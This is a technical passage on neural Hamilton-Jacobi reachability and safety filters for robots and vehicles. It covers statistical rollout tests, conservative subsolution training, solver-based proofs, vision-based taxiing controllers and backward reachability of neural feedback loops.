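|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% of the space | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

Retraining improved only the labels, because the outcomes came from the original control. Trajectories from some of the rocket's added states leave the region covered by training. The learned values there were poor, but their ordering of the states was still accurate enough to yield a control that worked. In the last problem, the original network had a usable control for at least 19 percent of the space, but its values were too inaccurate to identify those states.

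The test has since become a common way to compare training methods, and it is good at exposing bad tubes. Feng, Sahin and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ in their 2026 experiments on the gradient-free method. For the quadrotor at a gate, the reinforcement learning network labelled 68 percent of states safe, but no part of that set passed. The gradient-free network labelled 3.73 percent of states safe, and a subset covering 3.65 percent of the state space passed.

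A set can pass the test and still carry considerable risk. In the narrow passage, the whole set of ordinary traffic positions passed even though 286 of 100,000 runs failed, because ε = 0.01 allows failure from up to 1% of starts.

### Where the unsafe states can hide

The guarantee bounds the probability that a state drawn from the sampling distribution, which is usually uniform over the set, is unsafe. It does not ensure that any particular state is safe. If ε is 0.001 and all the unsafe states lie in a thin layer that makes up 1 percent of the set, up to a tenth of that layer can be unsafe.

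The effect is milder for the three cars. The smaller set, which covers 56 percent of the space, had no observed failures, so the failures in the larger set lie almost entirely in the additional 25 percent of the space. If the permitted failures, 0.026 percent of the larger set, are all in that added region, the failure rate there is about 0.08 percent.

A safety filter makes this concentration dangerous because it intervenes only near the level, so the system enters the outer layer far more often than random sampling would suggest. Givens and colleagues found that misclassified states in Air3D did lie along the tube's edge. Their figures imply that only about 2 in 10,000 of the states DeepReach labelled safe were truly unsafe. But when they used the network as a filter against a pursuer that always turned toward the evader, 4.6 percent of runs from safe starts ended in a collision, compared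 with 17.8 percent without a filter. Not all of these collisions are due to wrong labels, since the learned control can also fail from a truly safe state. A rollout test would count those failures too, but only in proportion to how often it samples such states.

One remedy is to raise the level further. In Air3D, Givens and colleagues had to raise it to at least 0.03 before the DeepReach and MADR filters avoided all collisions. Those filters then intervened 60 to 80 percent more often than a filter whose network had learned to be conservative.

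Another remedy is to change the sampling distribution, since the binomial bound holds for any distribution. An engineer can test the outer layer separately or draw states from recorded operation. The ten groups in the 2022 experiment help similarly because the bound holds within each group. For a single state, the engineer can simulate the learned control from that state before relying on it. This gives a definite answer if the simulator is accurate and there is no opponent.

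### Testing the filter as a whole

A safety filter can work well when the system starts inside a certified set. In a simulation by Feng, Qiu and Bansal, a racing car started inside the set certified for their 2025 network. Under its ordinary controller, the car crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it had no collisions in runs of 25 seconds and covered 187 metres on average. But the certificate doesn't cover these filtered runs, because it applies to a car that follows the learned control from the start, and the filter switches between two controllers.

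Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, address this with two separate tests. For the first, they run the uncorrected filter and take one random state from each run, so the sample comes from states reached while the filter is operating. At each sampled state, they measure how much the network overestimates the value that its own control achieves. They then subtract a high percentile of these errors from the network's value, and the filter switches when the result reaches zero.

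The new threshold changes where the system goes, so the sampled states no longer represent the states it will visit. The second test therefore simulates complete runs of the final filter from random initial states and applies the binomial bound to the number of failures.

Tabbara and colleagues tried this on a ten-variable highway problem, in which a car overtakes another while a third approaches. The ordinary controller, which ignored the other cars, failed in 46 percent of 50 runs. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and corrected each one by the 94th percentile of its errors on 10,000 sampled states. With the resulting filters, between 2 and 22 percent of runs failed. The filter with the most failures had the largest correction. They suggest that it switched to the learned control so early that the control had to act in states that were rare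 in training. More cautious thresholds did not reliably reduce failures, although 50 runs are too few to show a clear trend.

They also combined the five networks by following, at each step, the one with the highest corrected value. Two of 50 runs failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as 12 percent at 95 percent confidence. The second test does cover switching between networks, but its result applies only to that ordinary controller and that distribution of starting states.

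### When the disturbance is an opponent

Lin and Bansal ran their tests without a disturbance, and in both papers they leave worst-case disturbances to future work. If the simulation includes an opponent, the binomial bound still holds, but only for the learned control against that opponent.

The choice of opponent can change the result considerably. In the six-dimensional pursuit game, Teoh and colleagues also matched each learned evader with its own method's pursuer:

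| Evader | Caught by the same method's pursuer | Caught by the grid solution's pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| MADR | 17% | 17% |
| DeepReach | 45% | 71% |
| ISAACS | 32% | 60% |

A test against DeepReach's own pursuer would have missed more than a third of the failures that the better pursuer caused, and nearly half for ISAACS. MADR did equally badly against both pursuers, but we know this only because the game has a grid solution. It also isn't obvious in advance which opponent is stronger. Givens and colleagues tested the DeepReach filter against the simple pursuer and against one that followed a learned strategy. The simple pursuer caused slightly more collisions in Air3D (4.6 percent compared with 4.0) but far fewer in the six-variable version (3.4 percent compared with 9.8).

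If the disturbance is random wind with a known distribution, the simulator can draw the wind along with the starting state, and the bound then covers both. The bound still doesn't protect against the worst permitted wind. Testing several opponents and counting a state as unsafe if any of them succeeds makes the test stricter, but still leaves out untested opponents. Givens and colleagues apply the conformal bound to the residual, where the Hamiltonian already contains the worst disturbance, so they don't need a simulated opponent. A finite sample still leaves some states unchecked.

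## Bounds that hold at every state: one-sided training and machine-checked proofs

A learned tube contains the whole true tube if the learned value never exceeds the true value. Engineers cannot check this directly when the true value is unknown, but the comparison principle, a standard theorem about Hamilton-Jacobi equations, lets them check the residual instead. Computing the residual requires only the network and the equations of motion.

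### Why a subsolution gives a sound tube

A subsolution W satisfies two inequalities at every state and for every τ:

W ≤ g and ∂W/∂τ − H(x, p) ≤ 0

Here p is the gradient of W. The true value V satisfies both inequalities, with equality in at least one. By the comparison principle, a subsolution W never exceeds V. Every state in the true tube has V ≤ 0 and therefore W ≤ 0, so the set of states with W ≤ 0 contains the whole tube.

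If W is smooth, following a single trajectory shows why. Suppose W is 3 at the starting state, and the control always applies the input that is best according to the slope of W. As the remaining time runs down, W changes at the rate p·f − ∂W/∂τ. Whatever the disturbance does, p·f is at least H, so the second inequality ensures that W never falls. Since g is never below W, the margin stays at 3 or more, so V is at least 3. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* gives this argument for systems without a disturbance. Where W has kinks, it must also pass the viscosity test from above.

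For the car in front of a wall, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², assuming weaker brakes produces a subsolution. If the assumed braking is 4 m/s², W = s − v²/8 and H is v/4, so the residual is −v/4, which is never positive. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, W is −0.5 metres, although the true margin is 2 metres. The resulting tube is larger than necessary but sound.

Overestimating the car's braking deceleration as 6 m/s² gives W = s − v²/12 and a residual of v/6. At 10 m/s, this W puts the edge of the tube at 8.3 metres, although the car needs 10 metres to stop.

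A bound on the residual can correct such an error. If the residual of W is at most δ everywhere, then W − δτ is a subsolution, because subtracting δτ lowers the time derivative by δ, leaves the gradient unchanged and keeps the function below g. So W is at most V + δτ, and every state in the true tube for horizon T has W ≤ δT.

For the overrated brakes and speeds up to 10 m/s, δ is 1.67 m/s. With a two-second horizon, the corrected tube includes every state with W ≤ 3.3, which moves the tube's edge at 10 m/s from 8.3 to 11.7 metres. The correction is sound but overshoots the true edge by 1.7 metres. With a five-second horizon, the edge moves to 16.7 metres, although the true tube stops growing at two seconds.

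The bound is loose because it assumes the residual is at its largest throughout the trajectory. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2026) reports a one-dimensional test in which the largest sampled residual multiplied by the horizon was 0.122, about three times the measured error of 0.039.

With an infinite horizon, δT is infinite, so even a tiny residual may allow an unbounded error. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) gives an example where the residual shrinks as the system approaches equilibrium, but so slowly that its total over time is infinite.

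### An error that random samples rarely catch

A small average residual is no substitute for a bound at every state. Suppose a vehicle drifts toward a long straight wall at 1 m/s and can move parallel to the wall at up to 1 m/s. Let y be its distance to the wall and x its position along the wall. Sideways motion doesn't help, so the true value is V = y − τ. Now consider

W = y − min(|x|, τ)

This function satisfies the equation for the tube exactly, except on the lines x = 0 and |x| = τ, where it has kinks. With two seconds left, at x = 0 and one metre from the wall, W is 1 and V is −1. W has a false ridge along x = 0, as if moving toward that line could keep the vehicle away from the wall.

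A smooth network can copy this ridge by rounding it off in a thin strip. In the middle of the strip, the sideways slope is zero and the residual is 1, while outside the strip the residual can be almost zero. If the strip is 1 centimetre wide and the training region is 10 metres wide, only one in 1,000 randomly sampled states falls inside the strip. The average residual is then below 0.001, although the value is wrong by up to 2 metres. A bound on the residual at every state would have to be at least δ = 1. The corrected tube would then contain all states with W ≤ 2, including the misclassified state.

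*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* proves that, when there is no disturbance, any Lipschitz continuous function that starts at g and satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies at or above V, so this kind of error always has the same sign. With a disturbance, such a function can also lie below V, as the earlier false solution |x| − τ − 1 does.

The paper also shows that if W stays below g but exceeds V by b at some state, the positive residuals along the path produced by W's own control must add up to at least b. In the example, the vehicle stays on the ridge for two seconds with a residual of 1, which accounts for the whole 2-metre error.

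### Training toward the safe side

ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, replaces DeepReach's two-sided penalty with a mainly one-sided one, to train the network toward a subsolution. Givens and colleagues write the value as

V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ softplus(N(τ, x))

where N is the network's output and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. This is the formula with the exact boundary condition, except that the correction can only lower the value, so the learned value never exceeds g. Training has to take care only of the second inequality, using three penalties:

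- The main penalty applies wherever the residual is above −ε. The margin ε leaves room for small errors, and was 0.02 in most tests and 0.085 for a quadrotor.
- Another penalty applies where the residual is far from −ε and the value is also far below g. Without it, the network could satisfy both inequalities by calling every state unsafe.
- A weak penalty on residuals below −ε helps the optimization.

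The second penalty was essential. When a network was trained on Air3D with only the first penalty and no margin, it labelled every state unsafe. With this network as a safety filter, collisions occurred in 35 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent without a filter. The filter was always active, and the slopes of the learned value presumably gave little information about how to escape.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the equation with margin ε lies between V − ετ and V, so it is sound. For ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, it is at most 0.02 too low. A trained network only approximates this solution, so Givens and colleagues compared the networks with known solutions where possible. Air6D is the six-variable version of Air3D. Overlap is the volume that two tubes share divided by the volume they cover together.

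| System | Measure | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | States where the learned value does not exceed the true one | 66% | 96% |
| Air3D | Unsafe states labelled safe | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Air3D | Overlap with the true tube | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| Air6D | States where the learned value does not exceed the true one | 47% | 99% |
| Air6D | Unsafe states labelled safe | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Air6D | Overlap with the true tube | 0.950 | 0.924 |
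| Three vehicles, nine variables | Filtered runs with a collision | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | Filtered runs with a collision | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The overlap is slightly lower because of this caution, since the measure counts a false alarm as heavily as a false-safe state. For the quadrotor, DeepReach's filter hardly reduced collisions, which occurred in 8.5 percent of runs without any filter. ConDR's filter intervened in 1.4 percent of time steps and DeepReach's in 0.6 percent. The starting states had not been verified as safe, so it is unknown how many of ConDR's remaining collisions were avoidable.

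Givens and colleagues tested whether ConDR does more than raising the threshold would. They set each network's threshold just high enough that at most 1 percent of unsafe states were labelled safe. In Air3D, ConDR's tube then filled 8.82 percent of the space and DeepReach's filled 9.00 percent, while the true tube fills 8.63 percent. In Air6D, ConDR's tube filled 7.63 percent and DeepReach's filled 7.60 percent. ConDR therefore placed the tube's boundary slightly more accurately in Air3D, but in Air6D it labelled states no better than DeepReach with a raised threshold.

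The margin can also compensate for errors in the model. If the residual is at most −ε for the assumed dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the assumed one by at most ε, the learned value is still a subsolution for the true system. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. The collision rate stayed roughly constant until the relative change in speed reached about ε, then rose. Larger margins tolerated larger changes but reduced the overlap with the true tube roughly in proportion.

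None of these networks comes with a proof. ConDR's residual was positive at 1 to 3 percent of sampled states, compared with 25 to 52 percent for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 samples using conformal prediction and obtained 0.158 for ConDR's quadrotor network. This bound holds for 99 percent of the sampled space at 99.9 percent confidence. The residual could be much larger in the remaining 1 percent, which is easily large enough to contain a false ridge.

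### One subsolution for many obstacle layouts

When a warehouse is rearranged, a robot working in it needs a new tube, and retraining a network for the new layout takes too long. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* trains one network for any layout of round obstacles. Capping the safety margin at a constant leaves the safe set unchanged, and an obstacle can't affect the capped value if it is farther away than the cap plus the distance the robot can travel within the time horizon. For a car moving at 0.6 units per second, with a one-second horizon and a cap of 0.2, the network needs only the obstacles within 0.8 units as input.

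As in ConDR, the formula for the value keeps it below the margin, up to a small smoothing error. Training raises the value as far as possible while penalizing violations of the second inequality, so the claimed safe set starts out conservative and grows. The training program also searches the possible local layouts for the worst violations and trains on them again. On two million new test points, this search reduced the share of violations from 0.22 to 0.08 percent.

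In nine types of scene for the three-dimensional car, the network labeled 96.7 to 99.9 percent of the true safe set as safe. It produced no false-safe states beyond the tolerance of the grid solution, and its rollouts had no collisions. Each of six competing methods had false-safe states or collisions in some of these scenes. In a separate comparison, training on the ordinary two-sided loss reduced the missed share of the safe set from 0.89 to 0.69 percent, but produced false-safe states and collisions in up to 0.14 percent of rollouts.

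The network takes at most six obstacles as input, so the program merges extra ones into larger discs. In one cluttered scene, some merged discs were larger than any in training, and the network classified 784 unsafe grid points as safe. Checking whether the inputs are within the training range flags all of these points.

A ten-dimensional quadrotor collided in 0.004 to 0.16 percent of rollouts, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 percent for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. In rooms crowded with obstacles, the network labeled only 79 percent of a reference safe set as safe. The tests included no disturbance, and the paper explicitly disclaims formal soundness because training encourages the second inequality but does not guarantee it.

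### Searching the whole domain for a violation

Automated reasoning software can prove a residual bound without sampling. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) write the trained network and its derivatives as an explicit formula. They then use the solver dReal to search for any state and time at which the size of the residual exceeds a chosen bound. In a second query, they search for states where the network differs too much from g at τ = 0.

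The solver handles sines and other nonlinear functions. It tolerates small numerical deviations, so a violation it reports may not be real, but a report of no violation is a proof for the entire domain. When the solver reports a violation, the program trains the network further, with 10 percent of the samples near that point, and searches again.

If the initial error is at most ε₁ and the residual is at most ε₂ in size, the learned value differs from V by at most ε = ε₁ + ε₂T. The set of states with a learned value of at most ε then contains the true tube, and the set with a learned value of at most −ε lies inside it. Solanki and colleagues therefore obtain both an outer and an inner approximation, whereas ConDR aims only for the outer one.

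The method was demonstrated by computing a forward reachable set over one second for an object whose state is its position and velocity and whose control is its acceleration. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 sine units, preceded by a layer that computes powers of the inputs.

| Bound ε | Time for the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 seconds | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 seconds | Violation found |
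| 0.27, after 181 seconds of retraining | 2,735 seconds | Proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 seconds | Proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 seconds | Violation found |

Further training couldn't reach the last bound, so 0.243 was the best result. The starting function in this example is the squared distance from the origin minus 0.5, so an error of 0.243 would move the edge of the starting disc from a radius of 0.71 to 0.86. That is a large uncertainty for a system that a grid can solve easily.

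Finding a violation is quick because one point is enough, but a proof has to rule out violations at every point. Each 10 percent reduction in the bound roughly doubled the proof time. Solanki and colleagues say network size is the practical limit, because each additional layer or unit complicates the formula. ConDR's networks have 1,536 sine units, almost a hundred times as many as the network in this proof.

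### Proving that a set keeps the system inside

A proof becomes easier if it covers only the safe set and not the accuracy of the value. In Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, two properties are enough for a system that moves in discrete steps under a fixed controller:

1. No state labelled safe is in the failure set.
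2. From every state labelled safe, the next state is also labelled safe.

A system that starts in such a set stays there forever. For one given controller, the set is the counterpart of a viability domain. The proof holds even if the learned value is far from the true one, and it also works over an infinite horizon.

The networks use ReLU units, so each network is linear once we know which units output zero. The solver looks for a state that violates one of the two properties. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit outputs zero. The solver splits the problem into cases by fixing some of these variables, and discards groups of cases when bounds show that they can't contain a violation. If no case remains, the property holds everywhere.

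Yang and colleagues use value networks with two layers of 32 units. Such a network can have up to 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) linear pieces, so they add a training penalty that favours keeping neighbouring states on the same piece. A faster search along the edge of the claimed set removes most violations before the solver starts. They also train the network to include states that enter the claimed set in one step, because otherwise the set tends to shrink, sometimes to nothing.

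They obtained a proof for all nine of their test tasks on an ordinary eight-core processor. The last column gives the share of safe states that the proved set contains. A state counts as safe here if the fixed controller, starting from it, avoids failure for 100 steps.

| Task | State variables | Search and retraining | Final proof | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity on a line | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
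| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

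Nonlinear dynamics affect the proof time more than the number of variables does. The proof took 5.5 seconds for the six-dimensional arm, which has linear dynamics, and almost three minutes for the pole on a cart. The difficulty with the arm was finding violations, which become very sparse in six dimensions. The solver had to run 15 times, and the final set kept only 40 percent of the safe states. Yang and colleagues warn that verification time generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In one of their experiments, checking a small network for a four-dimensional system took more than two hours.

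For nonlinear systems, a more basic limit is that the proofs are valid only for a fitted approximation of the system. The solver can handle only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and failure functions with small fitted networks. A small prediction error near the edge of the set could take the real system out of it, and the model includes no disturbance to account for such errors. For the robot dog, even the controller's effect on the motion is part of a network fitted to recorded data.

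### Finding whole regions of violations

A gradient-based search finds isolated violations and can miss others far away. The slow solver then has to find the missed violations one at a time. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses randomly built decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and identify those that contain violations. It draws training states from all of these boxes and uses the same solver as before for the final proof.

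For the six-dimensional arm, the new method raised the average share of safe states in the proved set from 49 to 70 percent and cut the average total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds, over three runs of each method. For a four-variable model of a small racing car, the older method failed to produce a proof within 150 minutes, while the new one took 29 minutes and proved 62 percent of the safe states. For the pole on a cart, the time fell from 8,326 to 1,970 seconds, but the proved set still covered only about 45 percent of the safe states because boxes fit its curved boundary poorly.

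The value networks still had only 64 units. Clement and colleagues also obtained proofs with 128 units on the two-dimensional pendulum, but this is little evidence about whether proofs can be obtained for larger networks in six dimensions.

The racing car's certificate then served as a safety filter. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car collided every time under the ordinary controller, four times under the backup controller, and never with the filter. A physical car also avoided six obstacles on a track that was new to it. The proof doesn't fully cover these runs, because it assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant and that the fitted dynamics are exact. The simulated car also braked whenever its predicted state left the certified set, and braking is not part of the verified controller.

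### Certifying a small ball around one trajectory

Network size is no longer a limit if the proof is about the system's motion instead of the network. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for reach-avoid problems. The method simulates the learned policy from one state without a disturbance and records its controls. It then bounds how far the system can stray from this path if it starts near that state and applies the same controls under any permitted disturbance.

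The bound uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. If one time step can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor L, then after t steps the distance from the simulated path is at most

Δₜ = Lᵗ εₓ + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d

where εₓ is the radius of the ball of starting states, ε_d is the largest disturbance, and L_d limits the disturbance's effect in one step. If the simulated path reaches the target with enough room to spare, and stays far enough from failure until then, every start in the ball is certified. The learned policy only suggests the controls, so it can be a network of any size.

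The factor Lᵗ is a problem because it grows quickly. With L = 1.1 and no disturbance, a ball's radius grows from 1 centimetre to 4 centimetres after 15 steps and 17 centimetres after 30. With L = 1.3, it grows to half a metre and 26 metres over the same periods. The calculation is also pessimistic because it replays fixed controls, whereas a real controller would correct deviations along the way. Li and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the single constant with linear bounds on the dynamics and solves a series of convex optimization problems. This version is slower but can certify more states.

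Li and colleagues applied both versions to a race between two drones, with 12 state variables and 15 time steps, and to overtaking on a highway, with ten variables and 30 steps. In simulations with random disturbances, every run from the sets certified by the second version succeeded. From the larger set that the drone network only predicted to be safe, 89 percent of runs succeeded. A physical drone overtook its rival from 50 starting states in the certified set. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries or position-sensor failures from this result.

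Each check takes about a tenth of a second, and the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and time steps. A drone can check the ball around its current state during flight, and the ball also allows for some error in its position estimate. Certifying a whole region requires enough balls to cover it. Ten balls along each of 12 axes would require 10¹² checks, which would take about 3,000 years at ten per second.

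## Tubes for a system driven by a fixed neural network

In many robots a trained neural network is the controller and turns measurements or camera images directly into commands. An engineer who has to approve such a robot needs the tube for that network, not the tube for the best possible controller. Once the network is fixed as the policy π, nobody chooses the control any more, because at state x it is always π(x). The Hamiltonian keeps only the disturbance:

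H(x, p) = min over d of p · f(x, π(x), d)

The rest of the problem stays the same, with ∂V/∂τ = min(0, H) and V(0, x) = g(x).

Without a disturbance, H is p · f(x, π(x)), and only one path leads from each state. V is the smallest value of g along that path, so one rollout gives it up to simulation error, in any number of dimensions. The difficulty is covering the states between those where rollouts start.

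The car whose software brakes at half strength, 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, has the value function V = s − v²/5 for a long enough horizon, so from 22 metres at 10 m/s it stops 2 metres before the wall. From the formula, we also know that the car is safe from 22 metres at any speed up to about 10.4 m/s. If a network operates the brakes, we can't tell from a rollout at 10 m/s whether the car is safe at 10.1 m/s unless we can bound how much the network's output changes between the two states. Such bounds are often loose, and the differences they allow can grow at every time step.

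### What the best controller's tube leaves out

A car 15 metres from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s is outside the best controller's tube. Under the half-strength software, however, V is −5 at that state, so the car is inside the software's tube and hits the wall at 5 m/s two seconds later.

The best controller's tube therefore can't be used to verify the software. Outside that tube some safe control exists, but the network may not output it. A network that never brakes has the same best-controller tube as a perfect driver, because the tube depends only on what the brakes can do.

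### Policies that jump

The theory assumes that the velocity f(x, π(x), d) changes continuously with the state and at a bounded rate. Networks built from ReLU, tanh or sine units meet this condition, although the bound can be very large. A policy that scores several manoeuvres and picks the highest doesn't meet it, because a tiny change of state can change which manoeuvre scores highest.

Suppose a point moves on a line at speed 1, to the right if x ≥ 0 and to the left if x < 0. It fails when it reaches x = 1, so g = 1 − x. With two seconds left, V is −1 at x = 0 but about 1 just to the left of it. Interpolating between grid points on either side of this jump gives values that no path produces.

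If the policy instead steers toward the origin from both sides, the point reaches x = 0 and has no ordinary path from there, because the policy immediately reverses any move away. The usual remedy is to allow every velocity between the two at the jump, including zero. A safety analysis can let the disturbance choose among them. In the first example, this conservatively makes the start at x = 0 unsafe. A digital controller holds each command for a whole step, so there is always a next state, but its value function can still be discontinuous.

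A network's continuity can also cause problems. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a small robot around an obstacle, with headings given as angles from 0 to 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the desired heading was slightly above 0 on one side of the horizontal axis and slightly below 2π on the other, both of which point right. But a continuous network has to pass through all the angles in between, including π, which points straight back at the obstacle.

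The computed backward sets extended to the right of the obstacle, which exposed this flaw, and simulated samples confirmed it. The robot was still safe because it started on the left. If the angles had run from −π to π, the flaw would have been on the left, in the robot's way.

### Images in the loop

We have no formula for a camera-based controller's π, because nobody can write down the function that turns an aircraft's position on a runway into an image. But a grid solver needs the control only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore rendered the image from a simulated camera at every grid point, ran the controller on it and stored the resulting command. The solver then used this table of commands and needed no more images.

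The main example is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. A flight simulator renders the view from a camera on the right wing. From this image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a short formula converts the two estimates into a turn rate. Failure means being 10 metres or more from the centreline.

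The grid had 101 points per axis, so it required about a million images. Neighbouring points were 22 centimetres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres along it and about half a degree in heading. The analysis took 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days, at six seconds per trajectory, because each one needs new images along its path.

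That comparison favours the grid, because nobody has to simulate every grid state. Bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand with 99.9999 percent confidence would take 13,809 rollouts, or about 23 hours. But those rollouts would not show where the failures are, as the tube does.

### What made the aircraft leave the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect estimates, so that any difference between the tubes came from the network. The largest differences were near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft was close to an edge and facing outward, the camera showed only a small part of the runway and the estimates were poor. The tube was larger to the right of the centreline, because the camera on the right wing has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

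One part of the tube was unexpectedly large for starts 110 metres along the runway. In a simulated run from that part, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline, and the aircraft followed the marking off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one failure of this kind.

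At night the aircraft also succeeded from this start, because the marking was too dark to see. As a test of this explanation, only the marking was brightened in the night image, and the error in the estimated position grew. From another start, near the left edge and 190 metres along the runway, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness made the centreline hard to see.

Their second example was a wheeled robot driving through offices, with five state variables. A network used each image to pick the next waypoint, and a planner steered toward it. Here they computed the reach-avoid tube on a grid of 24 million points, which took 6.5 days, including six for the images. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, tried to pass through gaps narrower than itself and drove into a glass door. It also drove into one particular wall. When they changed the wall's colour, the network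 chose a waypoint on the floor instead.

The method works well for finding failures, because a single rollout can confirm each one. It doesn't prove that any state is safe. The solver interpolates between grid points, so it can miss a marking that misleads the network only when seen from a strip narrower than the grid spacing. Images from real cameras also differ from the simulator's.

### Putting the failures to use

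*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) added time of day and cloud cover as variables to account for lighting and weather, and replaced the grid with DeepReach. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 on a grid. The saving was small because rendering a million images and running the controller on them took most of the time, while training took two hours.

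They then used the learned tubes to train a failure detector, a second network that predicts from a single image whether the aircraft is heading for a failure. They labelled an image a failure if the state that produced it lay in the tube. Labelling images by the size of the estimation error would have been simpler but misleading, since some large errors did no harm, apparently because the controller recovered later, and some small ones took the aircraft off the runway. Disagreement among five separately trained networks was no better a warning sign, since in some states all five agreed on a wrong estimate.

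Conformal prediction set the detector's threshold, with a target of catching 99.5 percent of failure images. The detector caught an average of 99.2 percent of failures in evening images, which were not in the training data. The stricter threshold also flagged more safe images, and overall accuracy fell from 94.3 to 89.8 percent. Accuracy was only about 71 percent at San Francisco, one of two airports kept out of the training data. The statistical guarantee applies to images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it does not cover a new airport or time of day. It also assumes the learned tube's labels are correct.

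One fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flagged an image, which shrank the tube from 25.75 to 14.83 percent of the state space. At 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 metres even if the detector flags every image. The runway's edge is only 10 metres from the centreline, so this slow stop probably explains many of the remaining failures. Another fallback steered using a noisy satellite position instead of the camera, and it also made the tube much smaller.

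Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the original network on failure images as well. They warn that retraining can introduce new failures, so each retrained network needs a new tube.

### Bounding the network's output

To prove that a region is safe, one has to bound the network's output over the whole region and not just at selected points. Suppose we know only that the car's software brakes at between 2 and 3 m/s². We can then treat the braking as a disturbance within that range. At 10 m/s and with a five-second horizon, the edge of the tube depends on what we assume:

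| Braking assumed in the analysis | Distance from the wall to the tube's edge |
|---|---|
| Best possible, up to 5 m/s² | 10 metres |
| Exactly what the software does, 2.5 m/s² | 20 metres |
| The worst value between 2 and 3 m/s² | 25 metres |
| The worst value between 0 and 5 m/s² | 50 metres |

The last two rows are sound for this software but too large. Tighter bounds on its output bring the edge closer to 20 metres.

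Rober and colleagues apply this idea to systems that move in discrete steps. For linear systems, each backward step works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted control leads into the failure set.
2. Bound the network's output over that box from above and below with linear functions of the state.
3. Find the smallest box that contains every state from which an output between these bounds leads into the failure set.

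The third part requires solving two linear optimization problems per state variable. Later steps start from the boxes already found and keep the constraints from all the steps in between. If no initial state lies in any of the boxes, the network is safe for the number of steps computed.

Both the linear bounds and the boxes add states that don't belong to the true set. For a system with two state variables and a network with only ten hidden units, Rober and colleagues compared the last computed box with the tightest box around the true set. Their simplest algorithm gave a box with about 25 times the area of the tightest one. A newer algorithm, which took about as long to run, reduced the ratio to less than six, and the slowest reduced it to four.

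Dividing a box into pieces tightens the bounds, but with equal division the number of pieces multiplies with every added variable. For a linearized quadrotor with six variables, equal division needed 15,625 pieces and took 1,365 seconds, while dividing only where it helped needed 750 pieces and took 28 seconds. In both cases the first backward box lay inside the failure set, which proved that later ones would too.

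With a fixed policy, exact forward and backward analyses give the same answer, but analyses that use boxes may not. In an example from Rober and colleagues, some of a robot's paths passed above an obstacle and others passed below it. A forward box had to contain both groups of paths, so it also contained the obstacle, and the forward analysis could not show that the robot was safe. The backward boxes stayed close to the obstacle, and the backward analysis proved that the robot was safe. The forward calculation took 0.5 seconds and the backward one took 2 seconds.

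### Nonlinear systems and larger networks

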